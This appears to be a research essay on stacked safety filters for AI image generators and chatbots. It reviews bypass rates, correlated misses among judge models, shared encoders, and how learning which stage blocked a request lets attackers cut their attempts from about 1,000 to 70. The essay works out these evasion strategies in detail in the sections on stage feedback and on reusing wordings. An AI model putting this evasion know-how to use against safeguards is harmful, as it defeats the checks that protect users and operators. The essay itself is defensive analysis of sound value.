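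For the video generator Sora 2, OpenAI instead tested only the last stage. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse, then passed the results to the filters that scan video frames, captions and audio transcripts. The share of unsafe videos these filters blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. No prompt filter was used in this test, whereas in the actual service the output filters check only videos whose prompts have passed one. OpenAI did not publish a bypass rate for the prompt filter or for both stages together. If the prompt filter has the same effect as it did for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the output filters would catch a somewhat smaller share of unsafe videos in service than in the test.

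The September 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 don't measure the effect of any single filter stage. OpenAI compared two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. The filter design is close to that of 2.0, but language models now do the first policy check, and the monitor's training also covers the intent behind a prompt.

| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
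|---|---|---|---|
| The model produced a safe picture | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| The stack blocked the request or the picture | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| The user would have received a violating picture | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The middle row combines every check on the prompt, the uploads and the output, so the share that the image filter caught is unknown. None of the apparent improvements in the last row is statistically significant, overall or in any policy category. For sexual content the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52%, which would fit a drop from four pictures to one out of 193. The significant changes were in the first two rows. The new models drew safe pictures more often, so the stack had less to block. Any improvement may therefore be due as much to the generator as to the filters.

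Images 2.0 itself let through violations on 1.64% of attempts here, compared with 0.9% in its own test in April.

### Filters that hardly ever block

An image filter examines different evidence from a text filter, but this helps only if at least one of them can interpret what it examines. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scenes that look ordinary to most people but carry a harmful meaning in one culture. In parts of East Asia, for example, a picture of a man in a green cap beside his wife can mock him as a deceived husband. Without that cultural knowledge, both filters detect only a cap, whether in the text or in the picture.

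The benchmark contains 10,709 culture-specific prompts and 2,648 controls, which describe scenes that are plainly harmful anywhere. It covers six world regions and ten kinds of harm. Every coded meaning needed at least two independent documented sources, and a native speaker from the region reviewed each culture-specific prompt.

Jang and colleagues ran a subset of the prompts through five image generators. Four were versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download, and the fifth was FLUX.1-dev, a similar model. All five used the same text filter, but each had its own built-in image filter. The table shows the percentage of prompts that passed, first for culture-specific prompts and then for controls.

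| Generator | Text filter | Image filter | Both, if independent | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 98.9 / 92.1 | 98.9 / 96.4 | 97.8 / 88.8 | 97.8 / 90.0 |
| SDXL 0.9 | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.8 / 97.1 | 96.7 / 89.4 | 96.7 / 90.7 |
| SD3.5-M | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.8 / 92.1 | 96.7 / 84.8 | 96.7 / 87.1 |
| SD3.5-LT | 98.9 / 92.1 | 95.0 / 91.4 | 94.0 / 84.2 | 94.4 / 83.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 98.9 / 92.1 | 97.2 / 95.0 | 96.1 / 87.5 | 96.1 / 89.3 |

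On SD3.5-M, each filter let through 92.1% of the control prompts. If the filters acted independently, 84.8% (0.921 × 0.921) would pass both. The observed figure was 87.1%, which suggests that the filters tended to block the same prompts. Jang and colleagues don't state the size of the subset, but all their percentages fit 180 culture-specific prompts and 140 controls. If those counts are right, each filter blocked 11 controls and both blocked the same 4, only about three more than independence predicts.

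Those three prompts are enough to produce a φ of 0.31, which would matter a lot if the filters were strict. On SD3.5-LT, the same text filter blocked the same 11 controls, the image filter blocked 12 different ones, and φ was −0.09. These numbers are too small to establish a difference between the two generators' filters.

More prompts would help, but independence is hard to test with filters that rarely block. At the SD3.5-M rates, the share of prompts that pass both filters can't be lower than 84.3%, the result if the filters never block the same prompt. Independent filters would let through less than one additional prompt, so a test of this size can't distinguish them from filters with opposite strengths.

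For the culture-specific prompts, multiplying the two filters' pass rates seems to predict the joint pass rate almost perfectly in every row. But the text filter blocked only 2 of the 180 prompts, so even complete overlap would have changed the joint rate by no more than 1.1 percentage points. Jang and colleagues observe that the gap between culture-specific and control prompts widens when a prompt must pass both filters, which they attribute to controls that pass one filter but often still contain a cue that the other catches. The gap can widen without this effect, because if each filter blocks more controls than culture-specific prompts, the two gaps roughly add up even when the filters fail independently. On four of the five generators, the two filters blocked the same controls more often than independence predicts, so a control that passed the text filter was, if anything, less likely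 than average to be blocked by the image filter.

The overlap between the filters hardly affects the evasion cost here, because filters this permissive would take few attempts to get past however they were arranged. On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters, so an attacker would need 1.04 attempts to get past them, and about 1.13 for the controls.

A stricter text filter doesn't change the image filter's contribution. In a separate test on all the prompts, Jang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, blocked 54.4% of the culture-specific prompts and 50.5% of the controls. Stable Diffusion's own image checker blocked 0.8% and 3.1% of the resulting pictures. They don't report a combined block rate, but Llama Guard alone lets through 45.6% of the culture-specific prompts, and the image checker would reduce that only to 44.8% even if every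 picture it blocked came from a prompt that Llama Guard missed.

The checker is weak here because it mainly detects sexual content. On 1,680 prompts from another benchmark, it let through 93.3% of the images overall but only 35.8% in the sexual category. As a second stage, it is useful for blocking sexual images but adds almost nothing for other kinds.

### One stage compared with two

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attack success averaged 45.3% against text filters alone, 34.6% against image filters alone, and 33.6% against both. Taken at face value, these results mean that adding an image filter to a text filter lowers attack success by 11.7 percentage points, while adding a text filter to an image filter lowers it by only one.

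However, these averages aren't directly comparable, because they cover three text filters, six image filters and seven pairs, and two of the image filters apparently belong to no pair. One of those two had the lowest attack success of any filter in the test, 22.7%, which makes the image-filter average lower than it would be for only the filters that Zhao and colleagues combined. Comparing each pair with its own image filter shows attack success falling from 36.6% for the image filter alone to 33.6% for the pair, so the text filter contributes three points rather than one.

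Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The comparison seems to rest on 30 target prompts, so three percentage points amount to about one prompt. In one pair, attack success rose from 36.0% to 43.7% after a text filter was added to an image filter. The rise may be noise, or a block may have led the attack to try wording that worked better.

The larger difference, between text filters alone and both stages, is more credible. It barely changes after matching, at 11 points. It also fits how the filters work, since an attack that changes the wording can make a prompt look harmless without hiding what the generator draws. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that use a plain prompt and try to disguise the picture, where the text filter might do most of the blocking.

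### One wording, many pictures

The two stages also differ in what happens after the first success. A fixed text filter gives the same verdict every time it receives the same prompt. An attacker who has found a wording that passes can use it again without searching for another. The generator starts from new random noise each time, so the image filter has a new picture to judge. Suppose it takes T attempts on average to find a wording that passes and I pictures to get one past the image filter. Obtaining k pictures then costs roughly

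T + k × I

attempts. With T = 20 and I = 10, the first picture costs about 30 attempts and fifty pictures cost about 520. Without the text filter the costs would be 10 and 500. The text filter therefore triples the price of one picture but adds only 4% to the price of fifty. An attacker who had to find a new wording for every attempt would need 200 attempts per picture and 10,000 for fifty.

This argument for the image filter assumes that the filter's verdicts on successive pictures are independent once the wording is fixed, which may not be true. If a wording reliably produces pictures of the kind the filter misses, most of the effort of evading the image filter is also needed only once, because judging each picture separately makes little difference when the pictures are nearly alike.

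Zhao and colleagues submitted their attack prompts a second time. Attack success fell from 45.3% to 37.7% against text filters alone, from 34.6% to 28.9% against image filters alone, and from 33.6% to 27.5% against both, a relative drop of 16% to 18% in each case. A fixed text filter should have passed the same prompts again, so the drop against text filters probably came from the generator drawing a different picture. The image filters seem to add no further loss. This suggests that a wording that gets past an image filter once will usually do so again, though this is a rough comparison of averages, and some prompts may have failed the first time and succeeded the second.

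If so, later pictures take far fewer attempts than the formula implies. Suppose the first picture takes 30 attempts as before and each later one takes 1.2, which is about what the fall from 33.6% to 27.5% would imply. Fifty pictures then take about 90 attempts instead of 520. The image filter still increases the number of attempts needed for the first success, but it may add few attempts per picture for an attacker who has found a good wording.

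The operator can update the text filter, or use one whose result depends on more than the prompt, so that the attacker has to find a wording that passes again. The first check in ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses language models, which can give different results for the same text if their output involves random sampling. A wording that passed once might then fail later, although a blocked one might also pass on a second try.

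Account suspensions can also make it harder to evade the filters repeatedly. For pictures that could help someone make biological weapons, OpenAI combines automated review of past conversations with human review, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse. An attacker who has found a way past both filters may still have to replace an account before reaching the fiftieth picture.

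## Do filters that share a representation count as separate filters?

A shared representation, meaning one encoding of text or images that several stages use, is a reason to test for joint failures, but it doesn't prove that they will occur. Two filters can read the same internal encoding of a request and still fail on different requests, and filters from rival companies with no component in common can fail together. Research has shown that language models doing the same job tend to make the same mistakes, but not that similar encodings are the cause.

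### Four kinds of sharing

The simplest case is a single model that judges both the request and the result, like the monitor in OpenAI's image service. Both checks use the same weights and the same learned interpretation of the policy, but on different inputs. If the model has not learned that a symbol is hateful, it will probably miss the symbol in both the prompt and the image. But if the prompt describes a forbidden scene in innocent words, the model can still detect the scene in the image.

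A generator and a filter can also share a pretrained encoder. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion come close to this, though they share less than it first seems. They rely on CLIP, a model whose text and image encoders were trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar encodings. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the generator receives each prompt through the text encoder of one version, CLIP ViT-L/14, which the developers left unchanged. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the same version of CLIP as the image filter's parent model. The filter compares the finished picture with a fixed list of forbidden concepts in CLIP's encoding space, using a hand-set weight for each concept, as DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4* explains.

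The generator and the filter both build on the same pretrained model, CLIP, but the generator uses its encoding of the prompt and the filter uses its encoding of the picture. The filter never reads the prompt, so wording that confuses the text encoder won't necessarily confuse the filter. The filter's most obvious weakness is that it caught many sexual images but few others in tests by Jang and colleagues. The filter used the same encoder for all of them, so its list of concepts probably explains more of the difference than the encoder does.

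Some prompt filters can share a text encoder with the generator. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a filter that passes CLIP's encoding of the prompt through a small additional network, which rearranges the encodings for safety. The developers left CLIP frozen because retraining it would be expensive and hard to fit into existing systems. The filter would share its encoder with any generator that uses the same version of CLIP.

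If an encoder encodes a violent prompt as if it were harmless, two filters that share the encoder may both let the prompt through. But if the generator also uses that encoder, it may draw something harmless, so the attacker benefits only if the generator can still use a detail that is missing from the filter's encoding. This could happen with CLIP, because the generator receives an encoding of each token in the prompt, while a filter may use a single encoding of the whole prompt.

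A probe that reads the guarded model's activations raises the same issue, and Alotaibi and Ahmed included two in their seven-stage stack. To give a useful answer to a forbidden question, a model must encode the question's meaning, so its activations contain evidence of that meaning. An attacker has to keep the probe from detecting this evidence while leaving the model able to interpret the question. That may be hard, but it may be easy if the probe relies on a pattern the model doesn't need for its answer.

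Sharing is least visible when the filters are separate models that learned from similar data or policies. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers models that write, defend and test software, and lists six things two of them may have in common:

- training data
- lineage, such as a common base model
- training procedure and vendor
- surrounding tools and instructions
- method of checking
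- the standard they check against

A second model bought from another company may have a different lineage, but both companies may have trained on much the same public text. Filters with different encoders can also share a written policy. If that policy leaves out a kind of harm, every filter that follows it faithfully will let that harm through.

### A geometric illustration

A simple model, which doesn't describe any real filter, illustrates why a shared encoding doesn't determine how much a second filter adds.

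Suppose an encoder turns each request into a point in a high-dimensional space. A linear filter multiplies the point's coordinates by fixed weights, adds the results, and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. The boundary between blocked and allowed points is flat, so the shortest way to get a blocked request through is to move its point perpendicular to the boundary. The length of this move is the margin, m.

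Suppose two linear filters read the same point and each blocks it with margin m. The distance the point must move to pass both depends on the angle between the shortest paths past each filter, which has cosine c. If c is 1, the paths have the same direction. If c is 0, they are perpendicular, and taking the shortest path past one filter brings the point no closer to passing the other. If c is negative, that path takes the point further into the region the other filter blocks.

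Call the two directions u and v, each of length 1. A change d gets past both filters if d·u and d·v are both at least m. The shortest such change lies halfway between the two directions, so d = a(u + v) for some number a. Then d·u = a(1 + c), which must equal m, so a = m/(1 + c). The length of u + v is √(2 + 2c), and multiplying the two gives

smallest change that passes both = m√(2/(1 + c))

This is the distance for an attacker who knows which direction to move the point. Another attacker might try random changes. Suppose each change moves the point by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and m is 2. One filter lets through 2.3% of the changes, so the attacker needs about 44 tries on average. Two perpendicular filters fail independently, so the attacker needs about 1,930 tries on average to get past both.

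| Cosine c | Smallest change that passes both | Average random tries, m = 2 | Failure correlation φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | 44 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.03m | 75 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.15m | 247 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1.41m | 1,930 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2m | about 300,000 | −0.02 |

At c = 0, the second filter multiplies the number of random tries needed by 44 but adds only 41% to the distance that an optimising attacker must cover. Four filters at right angles to each other would take about 3.7 million random tries, but the shortest change that passes all four is only 2m. An evaluator who tests this stack with random rewordings could therefore reach a very different conclusion from one who uses an attack that follows the filters' scores, even if neither makes a mistake.

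The perpendicular filters share every coordinate of their representation, yet their failures are uncorrelated, so filters that share an encoder can still fail independently. But zero correlation gives little protection against an attacker who can steer. The extra distance may force the attacker to search longer or accept a worse result, though we can't use the model to estimate how much longer or worse.

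Using separate encoders wouldn't necessarily change the geometry much. For small changes to an input, the geometry depends on which changes lower each filter's score. If two encoders respond to the same features of a text, the directions that lower their filters' scores can have a cosine near 1, even if the filters share no components.

One kind of failure does come from the shared encoder. If it gives a forbidden request the same encoding as an innocent one, no filter that reads only that encoding can tell them apart. Adding more such filters would block both requests or neither, so only a stage with other evidence could help.

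Real attackers face limits that the geometry leaves out. They usually can't see the encoding, and they can move through it only by changing words. The changed request must still produce what they want. These limits probably make the shortest path longer, or impossible to find, for most people attacking a commercial service.

### Judges that miss the same actions

Yang's study tested filters mostly of the fourth kind, separate models doing the same job. AI agents are models that can run commands as well as write text, and these filters check each proposed command before it runs. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One filter used 174 fixed text patterns and no model. The other four were *judges*, chat models that read an action and returned a verdict. One was recorded as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and three were Claude models from Anthropic. Nobody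 adapted the actions to get past the filters.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first had missed, compared with a tenth of all the forbidden actions. Someone drawing actions at random from this set would need about 10 tries to get past one judge and 19 to get past both, rather than the 90 expected if their misses were independent. Getting past the rules and one judge would take 80.

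Any two judges together were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. These figures count an action as missed if a judge only sent it to a human for review. By the same count, all four judges together were worth 1.65 layers, less than the rules plus any one judge. If sending an action for review counts as stopping it, the ranges widen slightly, to 1.21–1.57 for two judges and 1.80–2.13 for the rules plus one judge.

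Pairing judges from different vendors helped little. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 scored 1.34 to 1.44, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models. This small gap is doubtful, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with larger batches and no record of the exact model version. Yang also tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on 431 of the forbidden actions. It scored 1.83 when paired with the rules, but only 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with the other judges. The lowest score was with GPT-5.5, so even two judges from different companies and separate collections overlapped heavily.

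Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data are compatible with the odds of one missing a case being anywhere from a third to ten times as high when the other misses it as when the other catches it. On another research team's collection of risky shell scripts, where every filter missed most cases, the rules and a judge were only about halfway from full overlap to independence. Pairs of judges were only 11% to 19% of the way.

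The rules can fail independently of the judge and still miss many forbidden actions. They missed 6% in the collections closest to their development but 53% in one that covered unfamiliar cloud systems. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Evading both filters then takes no more effort than evading the judge alone, even if the two appeared independent on a fixed test set.

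### Difficulty or a common way of seeing

The judges could miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any filter to catch, or because the judges encode actions in similar ways. To control for difficulty, Yang scored each action by how many filters outside the pair had missed it, then checked how much of the excess joint failure remained among actions with the same score.

The share of the excess explained by difficulty depended heavily on which other filters supplied the difficulty score. When the two remaining judges supplied it, difficulty accounted for 53.9% or 61.8% of the excess, depending on how reviews were counted. Adding the rules to the scorers lowered these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%, because what the rules miss is a weak indicator of what is hard for a judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a similar approach on safeguards around a chatbot and put the share at 71% or 83%,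 depending on the statistical model.

Yang rightly rejects attributing the remainder to shared representations. A few other filters give only a rough measure of difficulty, so the remainder still includes some of difficulty's real effect.

It is just as possible that the percentage overstates the role of difficulty. If all the judges encode a certain kind of action badly, the judges outside the pair will miss it too, and the action will receive a high difficulty score. An effect of similar representations would then count as difficulty.

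Yang tested a more specific explanation, that the judges share a weakness for disguised commands. Two judges missed disguised commands together less often than undisguised ones, the opposite of what a shared weakness would produce. But the commands with the clearest signs of disguise produced at most three joint misses, so the test could have failed to detect a moderate effect in either direction.

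### Common errors across many models

The overlap among judges fits a broader pattern of language models making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that several hundred models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

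These percentages describe whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can't serve as failure correlations for filters. φ describes how often both are wrong on the same inputs. A filter that only passes or blocks can be wrong about a forbidden request only by passing it, so two filters that both fail on it always agree. Multiple-choice questions may also have one wrong answer that is more plausible than the others, and models that work quite differently could still choose it.

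Another test by Kim and colleagues is closer to what a filter does. Twenty models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers measured whether the models departed from human ratings in the same direction. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these departures had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, which are subjective. If a person rated one résumé too harshly, all the models would seem to have made the same error.

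Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points in the larger set. These effects are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models, which is consistent with Yang's finding that switching vendors recovers little independence.

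Accuracy had a larger effect. Among the 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than an average pair. This held after adjusting for whether both came from the same company. If the same is true of filters, replacing two older guard models with better ones could lower each one's bypass rate but make their remaining failures overlap more. An operator who multiplied the new rates to estimate the combined bypass rate would then overestimate the improvement.

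Accurate models make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes may be concentrated on questions that are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. Good models would then appear to err together even when their judgement was sound. Comparing filters raises the same problem, because some apparent errors on borderline content are disagreements about the correct label.

Kim and colleagues mention similar representations as a possible reason that models make the same mistakes. They cite research that translated one model's encodings into another's, and research that found similar activations at similar depths in different networks. They did not test whether models with more similar encodings share more mistakes, so the link remains a hypothesis.

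They did show that shared errors can affect how one model evaluates another. When one model marked others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It especially overrated models from its own company or family. An output filter from the same family as the chatbot it checks might have a similar weakness, though marking factual answers is a different task from recognising harm.

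Ghanem proposes a ratio that could test for this weakness. For filters, it would be the output filter's miss rate on violations written by a chatbot from the same model family, divided by its miss rate on comparable violations from elsewhere. If a filter missed 6% of the first kind and 4% of the second, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the family connection makes no difference. Ghanem's claim that models from one family will fail together when they write, defend and test software is still a hypothesis, as he acknowledges.

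### Weak defences against altered images

Image-recognition researchers faced a similar question years earlier. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier misread it. Many defences against them had proved weak on their own, so He, Wei and colleagues asked in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) whether combining several weak ones would produce a strong one.

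In one experiment, He and colleagues put three detectors around the same image classifier and rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm, as a stack of filters would. The attacker knew how the classifier and detectors worked. Fooling the classifier without detectors took an average change of 0.11 on their scale, while getting past the classifier and all three detectors took 0.18, about 60% more. The larger change was still imperceptible, and the researchers describe it as only slightly more than the strongest detector required alone.

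As in the geometric illustration, combining detectors raised the distance by a modest fraction. Both the illustration and this result concern attackers who can optimise, and neither provides an estimate for someone rewording requests to a closed service, who can't see the filters' internals or adjust an input by tiny amounts.

In another experiment, He et al. tested a defence that reduces an image's colours, then a detector that combines colour reduction with smoothing. On handwritten digits, the average change needed to evade the defence rose from 3.86 with colour reduction alone to 4.76 with the combination. On colour photographs, the average fell from 0.945 to 0.601. This was probably because the search against colour reduction alone had missed smaller changes that would have worked, not because smoothing made the defence easier to beat. A successful attack shows that a change of a certain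 size is enough, but a better attack may succeed with a smaller one.

He and colleagues suggested that the three detectors added so little because attacks transferred between them, and tested whether images altered to fool one detector also fooled the others. Two of the detectors read the internal layers of the guarded classifier, much as a probe reads those of a chatbot. The third was a separate classifier trained on the images themselves.

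| Images altered to fool | Fooled the separate classifier | Fooled the inner-layer detector | Fooled the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate classifier | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| The inner-layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| The final-layer detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Attacks transferred no more often between the two detectors that read the same network than between the final-layer detector and the separate classifier, which suggests that reading the same network did not cause the transfer. The final-layer detector let through 92% of the images aimed at the inner-layer detector and 96% of those aimed at the separate classifier. Images aimed at the final-layer detector fooled the inner-layer detector 18% of the time and the separate classifier 21% of the time. With at most 100 images, the small difference within each pair of rates means little.

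The strength of the detectors explains the table better. The final-layer detector was easy to fool, so almost any attack that beat a stronger detector also got past it, while attacks made for it rarely worked on the others. This follows the rule that evading a stack takes at least as much effort as evading its hardest filter, which applies even when the filters share no representation. Since the two internal detectors read different layers, the experiment doesn't rule out a stronger effect for detectors that read the same layer.

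Later work disputed the pessimistic conclusion more than the measurements. *ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three weak defences are unlikely to withstand every kind of attack, but argues that the defences in a large, varied collection can complement each other. Its defences are classifiers, each trained on a differently transformed version of the images, with their predictions combined by methods such as majority voting. Unlike a stack, a vote can let an altered image through even when some of the classifiers recognise it correctly.

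### An experiment that could identify the cause

None of these studies varied only the representation. Yang's rules and judges differ in almost every way, including how they process text, the knowledge they contain and what they were built to catch. The models Kim and colleagues compared differ in data, size and training as well as encoding. An experiment could separate these factors with purpose-built filters.

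The researchers would start with several encoders and two training sets that cover the same policy with different examples. They would train one filter for each combination of encoder and training set, then a second copy of each with a different random starting point. This would produce four types of pair:

| | Same training examples | Different training examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Same encoder** | Two copies of one design | Only the encoder in common |
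| **Different encoders** | Only the examples in common | Neither in common |

The researchers would set every filter's threshold to let through the same share of forbidden requests, such as 10%, and run all the filters on the same requests. Differences in strictness or in the requests' difficulty then couldn't explain why some pairs of filters had higher joint bypass rates than others. The researchers wouldn't need to estimate difficulty from other filters' mistakes, the step that made Yang's percentages so hard to interpret.

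If a shared encoder causes joint failures, pairs of filters with the same encoder should fail together more often than pairs with different encoders, whichever examples they were trained on. If shared training examples are the cause, pairs trained on the same examples should fail together more often, whichever encoders they use. If all four types of pair fail together equally often and well above chance, the most likely cause is something all the filters still have in common, such as the policy or the difficulty of the requests.

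Suppose 5% of forbidden requests get past both filters when the filters share an encoder and 3% when they don't. With separate samples, researchers would need about 1,500 forbidden requests for each type of pair to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing every pair on the same requests would probably reduce that number. They would also need many encoders, because a result from two could reflect a peculiarity of either.

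The main difficulty is that separately trained encoders may already be alike. Filters with different encoders would then fail together almost as often as filters that share one, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that sharing a representation doesn't cause joint failures. They should therefore measure how similar each pair of encoders is, and include some encoders trained on very different data. A steady rise in joint failures with similarity would be much better evidence than a simple comparison of shared and separate encoders, provided that similarity didn't merely track some other feature, such as accuracy.

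Fixed requests would still leave targeted attacks untested, and filters with uncorrelated failures can be nearly as easy to evade deliberately as a single filter. A second round would need skilled attackers, each with the same budget and the same information about the filters. Some would attack one filter, and the researchers would check whether their successful requests also got past the other. Others would attack both filters together. Counting the attempts for each request and grading the answers that got through would show whether a separate encoder makes targeted attacks harder or only reduces accidental joint failures.

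The same design could test a filter that shares its encoder with the generator. The researchers should count forbidden pictures rather than prompts that pass the filter, because a prompt that distorts the shared encoder's output may also keep the generator from producing the forbidden picture. A filter on the generator's encoder could therefore let through more prompts than one on a separate encoder and still allow fewer forbidden pictures.

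## How much does an attacker gain from learning which filter blocked an attempt?

Stage feedback is any information that shows an attacker which stage blocked an attempt. With it, the attacker can keep a wording that has passed one filter while working on the next. For the earlier pair of filters, which let through 5% and 2% of attempts, this cuts the average number of attempts needed to pass both from about 1,000 to about 70.

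Even without an explicit message, an error code or a quick refusal can reveal which filter blocked an attempt. An answer that breaks off halfway shows that the prompt filter let the request through.

### What the attacker must be able to keep

Learning which filter blocked an attempt helps an attacker only if partial solutions can be combined. The method for getting a request past the prompt filter and the method for getting the answer past the output filter must fit in the same request and still work when used together. The answer must also remain useful to the attacker.

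Suppose the combined request produces a useless answer half the time. If this happens at random, getting a useful answer past the second filter takes about 100 attempts instead of 50, and the total rises from 70 to 120. Without feedback, the attacker would need 2,000 attempts under the same conditions. But if a particular wording always produces a useless answer, retrying it won't help, and the attacker has to find another wording that passes the first filter.

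### A test against a complete stack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested attacks on a chatbot with an input filter and an output filter. They report that the stack stopped every attempt of a standard attack, but let through 71% of forbidden requests when the tester could tell which stage had blocked an attempt, and 33% when the tester had prepared the attack on a substitute system.

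The rise from zero to 71% reflects more than feedback, because the standard attack took no account of the filters, while the researchers designed the other two attacks to defeat them. Nobody reran the 71% attack without the stage information. The 33% attack also had some feedback, because the researchers saved time by checking their prepared solutions against the target's filters one at a time. They expect that trying the solutions on the whole stack would work too, but they did not test this.

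The test favoured the defenders by using filters strict enough to refuse 15% of acceptable requests, far more than most services could tolerate. But it also favoured the attackers, because the chatbot and its filters were fairly small open models, a request counted as answered if any of 40 attempts succeeded, and 71% was the best result from four versions of the attack.

The four versions differed a lot, even though their parts had each worked alone. The parts interfered with each other, and some answers became less helpful or drifted off the subject. With the filters switched off, the attack did worse than the standard one. The difficulty of combining solutions therefore protected the stack somewhat, but much less than its perfect score against the standard attack suggested.

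### Hiding the stage

Some defences work against feedback and others against transfer. McKenzie and colleagues recommend all of those in the table except delaying refusals.

| Defence | Works against | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identical refusals from every stage | Feedback | A broken-off answer still reveals the stage |
| Running every stage even after a block | Feedback through timing | The operator pays for answers it discards |
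| Delaying refusals to hide timing differences | Feedback through timing | The right delay is hard to know |
| Keeping filters and their close relatives private | Transfer | Unrelated models share many mistakes |

The service can make refusals identical by having the chatbot write them even when a filter did the blocking. Timing is harder to disguise, because a prompt filter can refuse a request before the chatbot starts writing. Running the remaining stages anyway removes the difference. If the prompt filter blocks 1% of ordinary traffic, the service generates roughly 1% more answers, which seems affordable, although someone sending thousands of forbidden requests would raise the bill.

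Stopping at the first block and delaying the refusal might take less computation than running every filter. *Mirage* (2026) uses a similar delay against a different leak, in which a language-model server reuses stored work for text it has already processed, and the faster reply reveals that someone sent the same text before. The server still reuses the work but holds the reply back for as long as repeating the work would have taken. A filter stack's delay should likewise match the time a full run would have taken, but that time depends on the length of an answer the chatbot never wrote.

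A service that displays an answer as the chatbot writes it can hide a block by the output filter only by withholding the whole answer until the filter approves it. OpenAI may withhold text from users it suspects while it runs additional checks, and it shows them no text if the request fails. Other users still get fast answers. But the pause is itself a sign of a check, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check can slow a response.

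Partial concealment achieves less than one might expect. Suppose the service reveals the stage in only a fraction r of the cases in which an attempt passes the prompt filter and fails at the output filter. Until the attacker notices any progress, each attempt has a 0.001 chance of passing both filters by luck and a 0.05 × 0.98 × r = 0.049r chance of revealing a wording worth keeping. After that, the output filter takes another 50 attempts on average, so

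average attempts = (1 + 50 × 0.049r) / (0.001 + 0.049r)

| Share of these blocks that reveal the stage | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 690 |
| 10% | 210 |
| 50% | 87 |
| 100% | 69 |

A leak that reveals the blocking filter only one time in ten already cuts the attempts an attacker needs by nearly four fifths. The formula assumes that the signal is always accurate, but timing differences would sometimes be misleading, and an attacker who kept a useless wording as a result would waste attempts on it. A noisy leak therefore helps the attacker less than these figures suggest.

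These measures don't stop an attacker who prepares on a substitute system, where they can see which filter blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues consider attacks that transfer from a substitute harder to prevent. They advise developers not to release their filters or close relatives of them, whether as downloadable models or as separate moderation services, and to train filters on private data or build them from an unreleased model. This should help, but keeping a filter secret doesn't remove the mistakes it shares with public ones. In their test, the substitute ran on a different company's model with much simpler instructions, and a third of the requests still got through.

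Blocking an attack can conflict with hiding which filter blocked it. According to McKenzie and colleagues, an output filter that checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it would have defeated their transferred attack. But if the user can watch the answer appear, they can tell that the output filter stepped in when the text is cut short. An operator could do both by checking the answer as it is written and displaying it only at the end, but this would make the service slower for everyone.

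### What account closures add

Feedback matters more when failed attempts use up something besides the attacker's time. Suppose a service closes an account after ten blocked attempts. An attacker who needs about 1,000 tries without feedback will go through roughly 100 accounts, while one who needs about 70 tries with feedback will go through roughly seven. If each account takes two hours to obtain, feedback reduces the time spent obtaining them from about 200 hours to 14. With the leak that works one time in ten, the attacker needs about 21 accounts.

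The example assumes that the service counts only blocked attempts and never resets the count. It also assumes that a wording found on one account works on the next, and that the operator doesn't link the new account to the old one or examine it more strictly. An operator who could recognise returning users would make evasion harder in both cases, and might stop the attacker with seven accounts as reliably as the one with 100.

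OpenAI sends a warning when an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, and ends its access if they continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, so the duration of an attack matters as well as the number of attempts. If a developer's product has many users, OpenAI can block a single user through an identifier that the developer supplies. It also asks the developer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. If the developer doesn't stop them, each replacement account may cost an attacker almost nothing.

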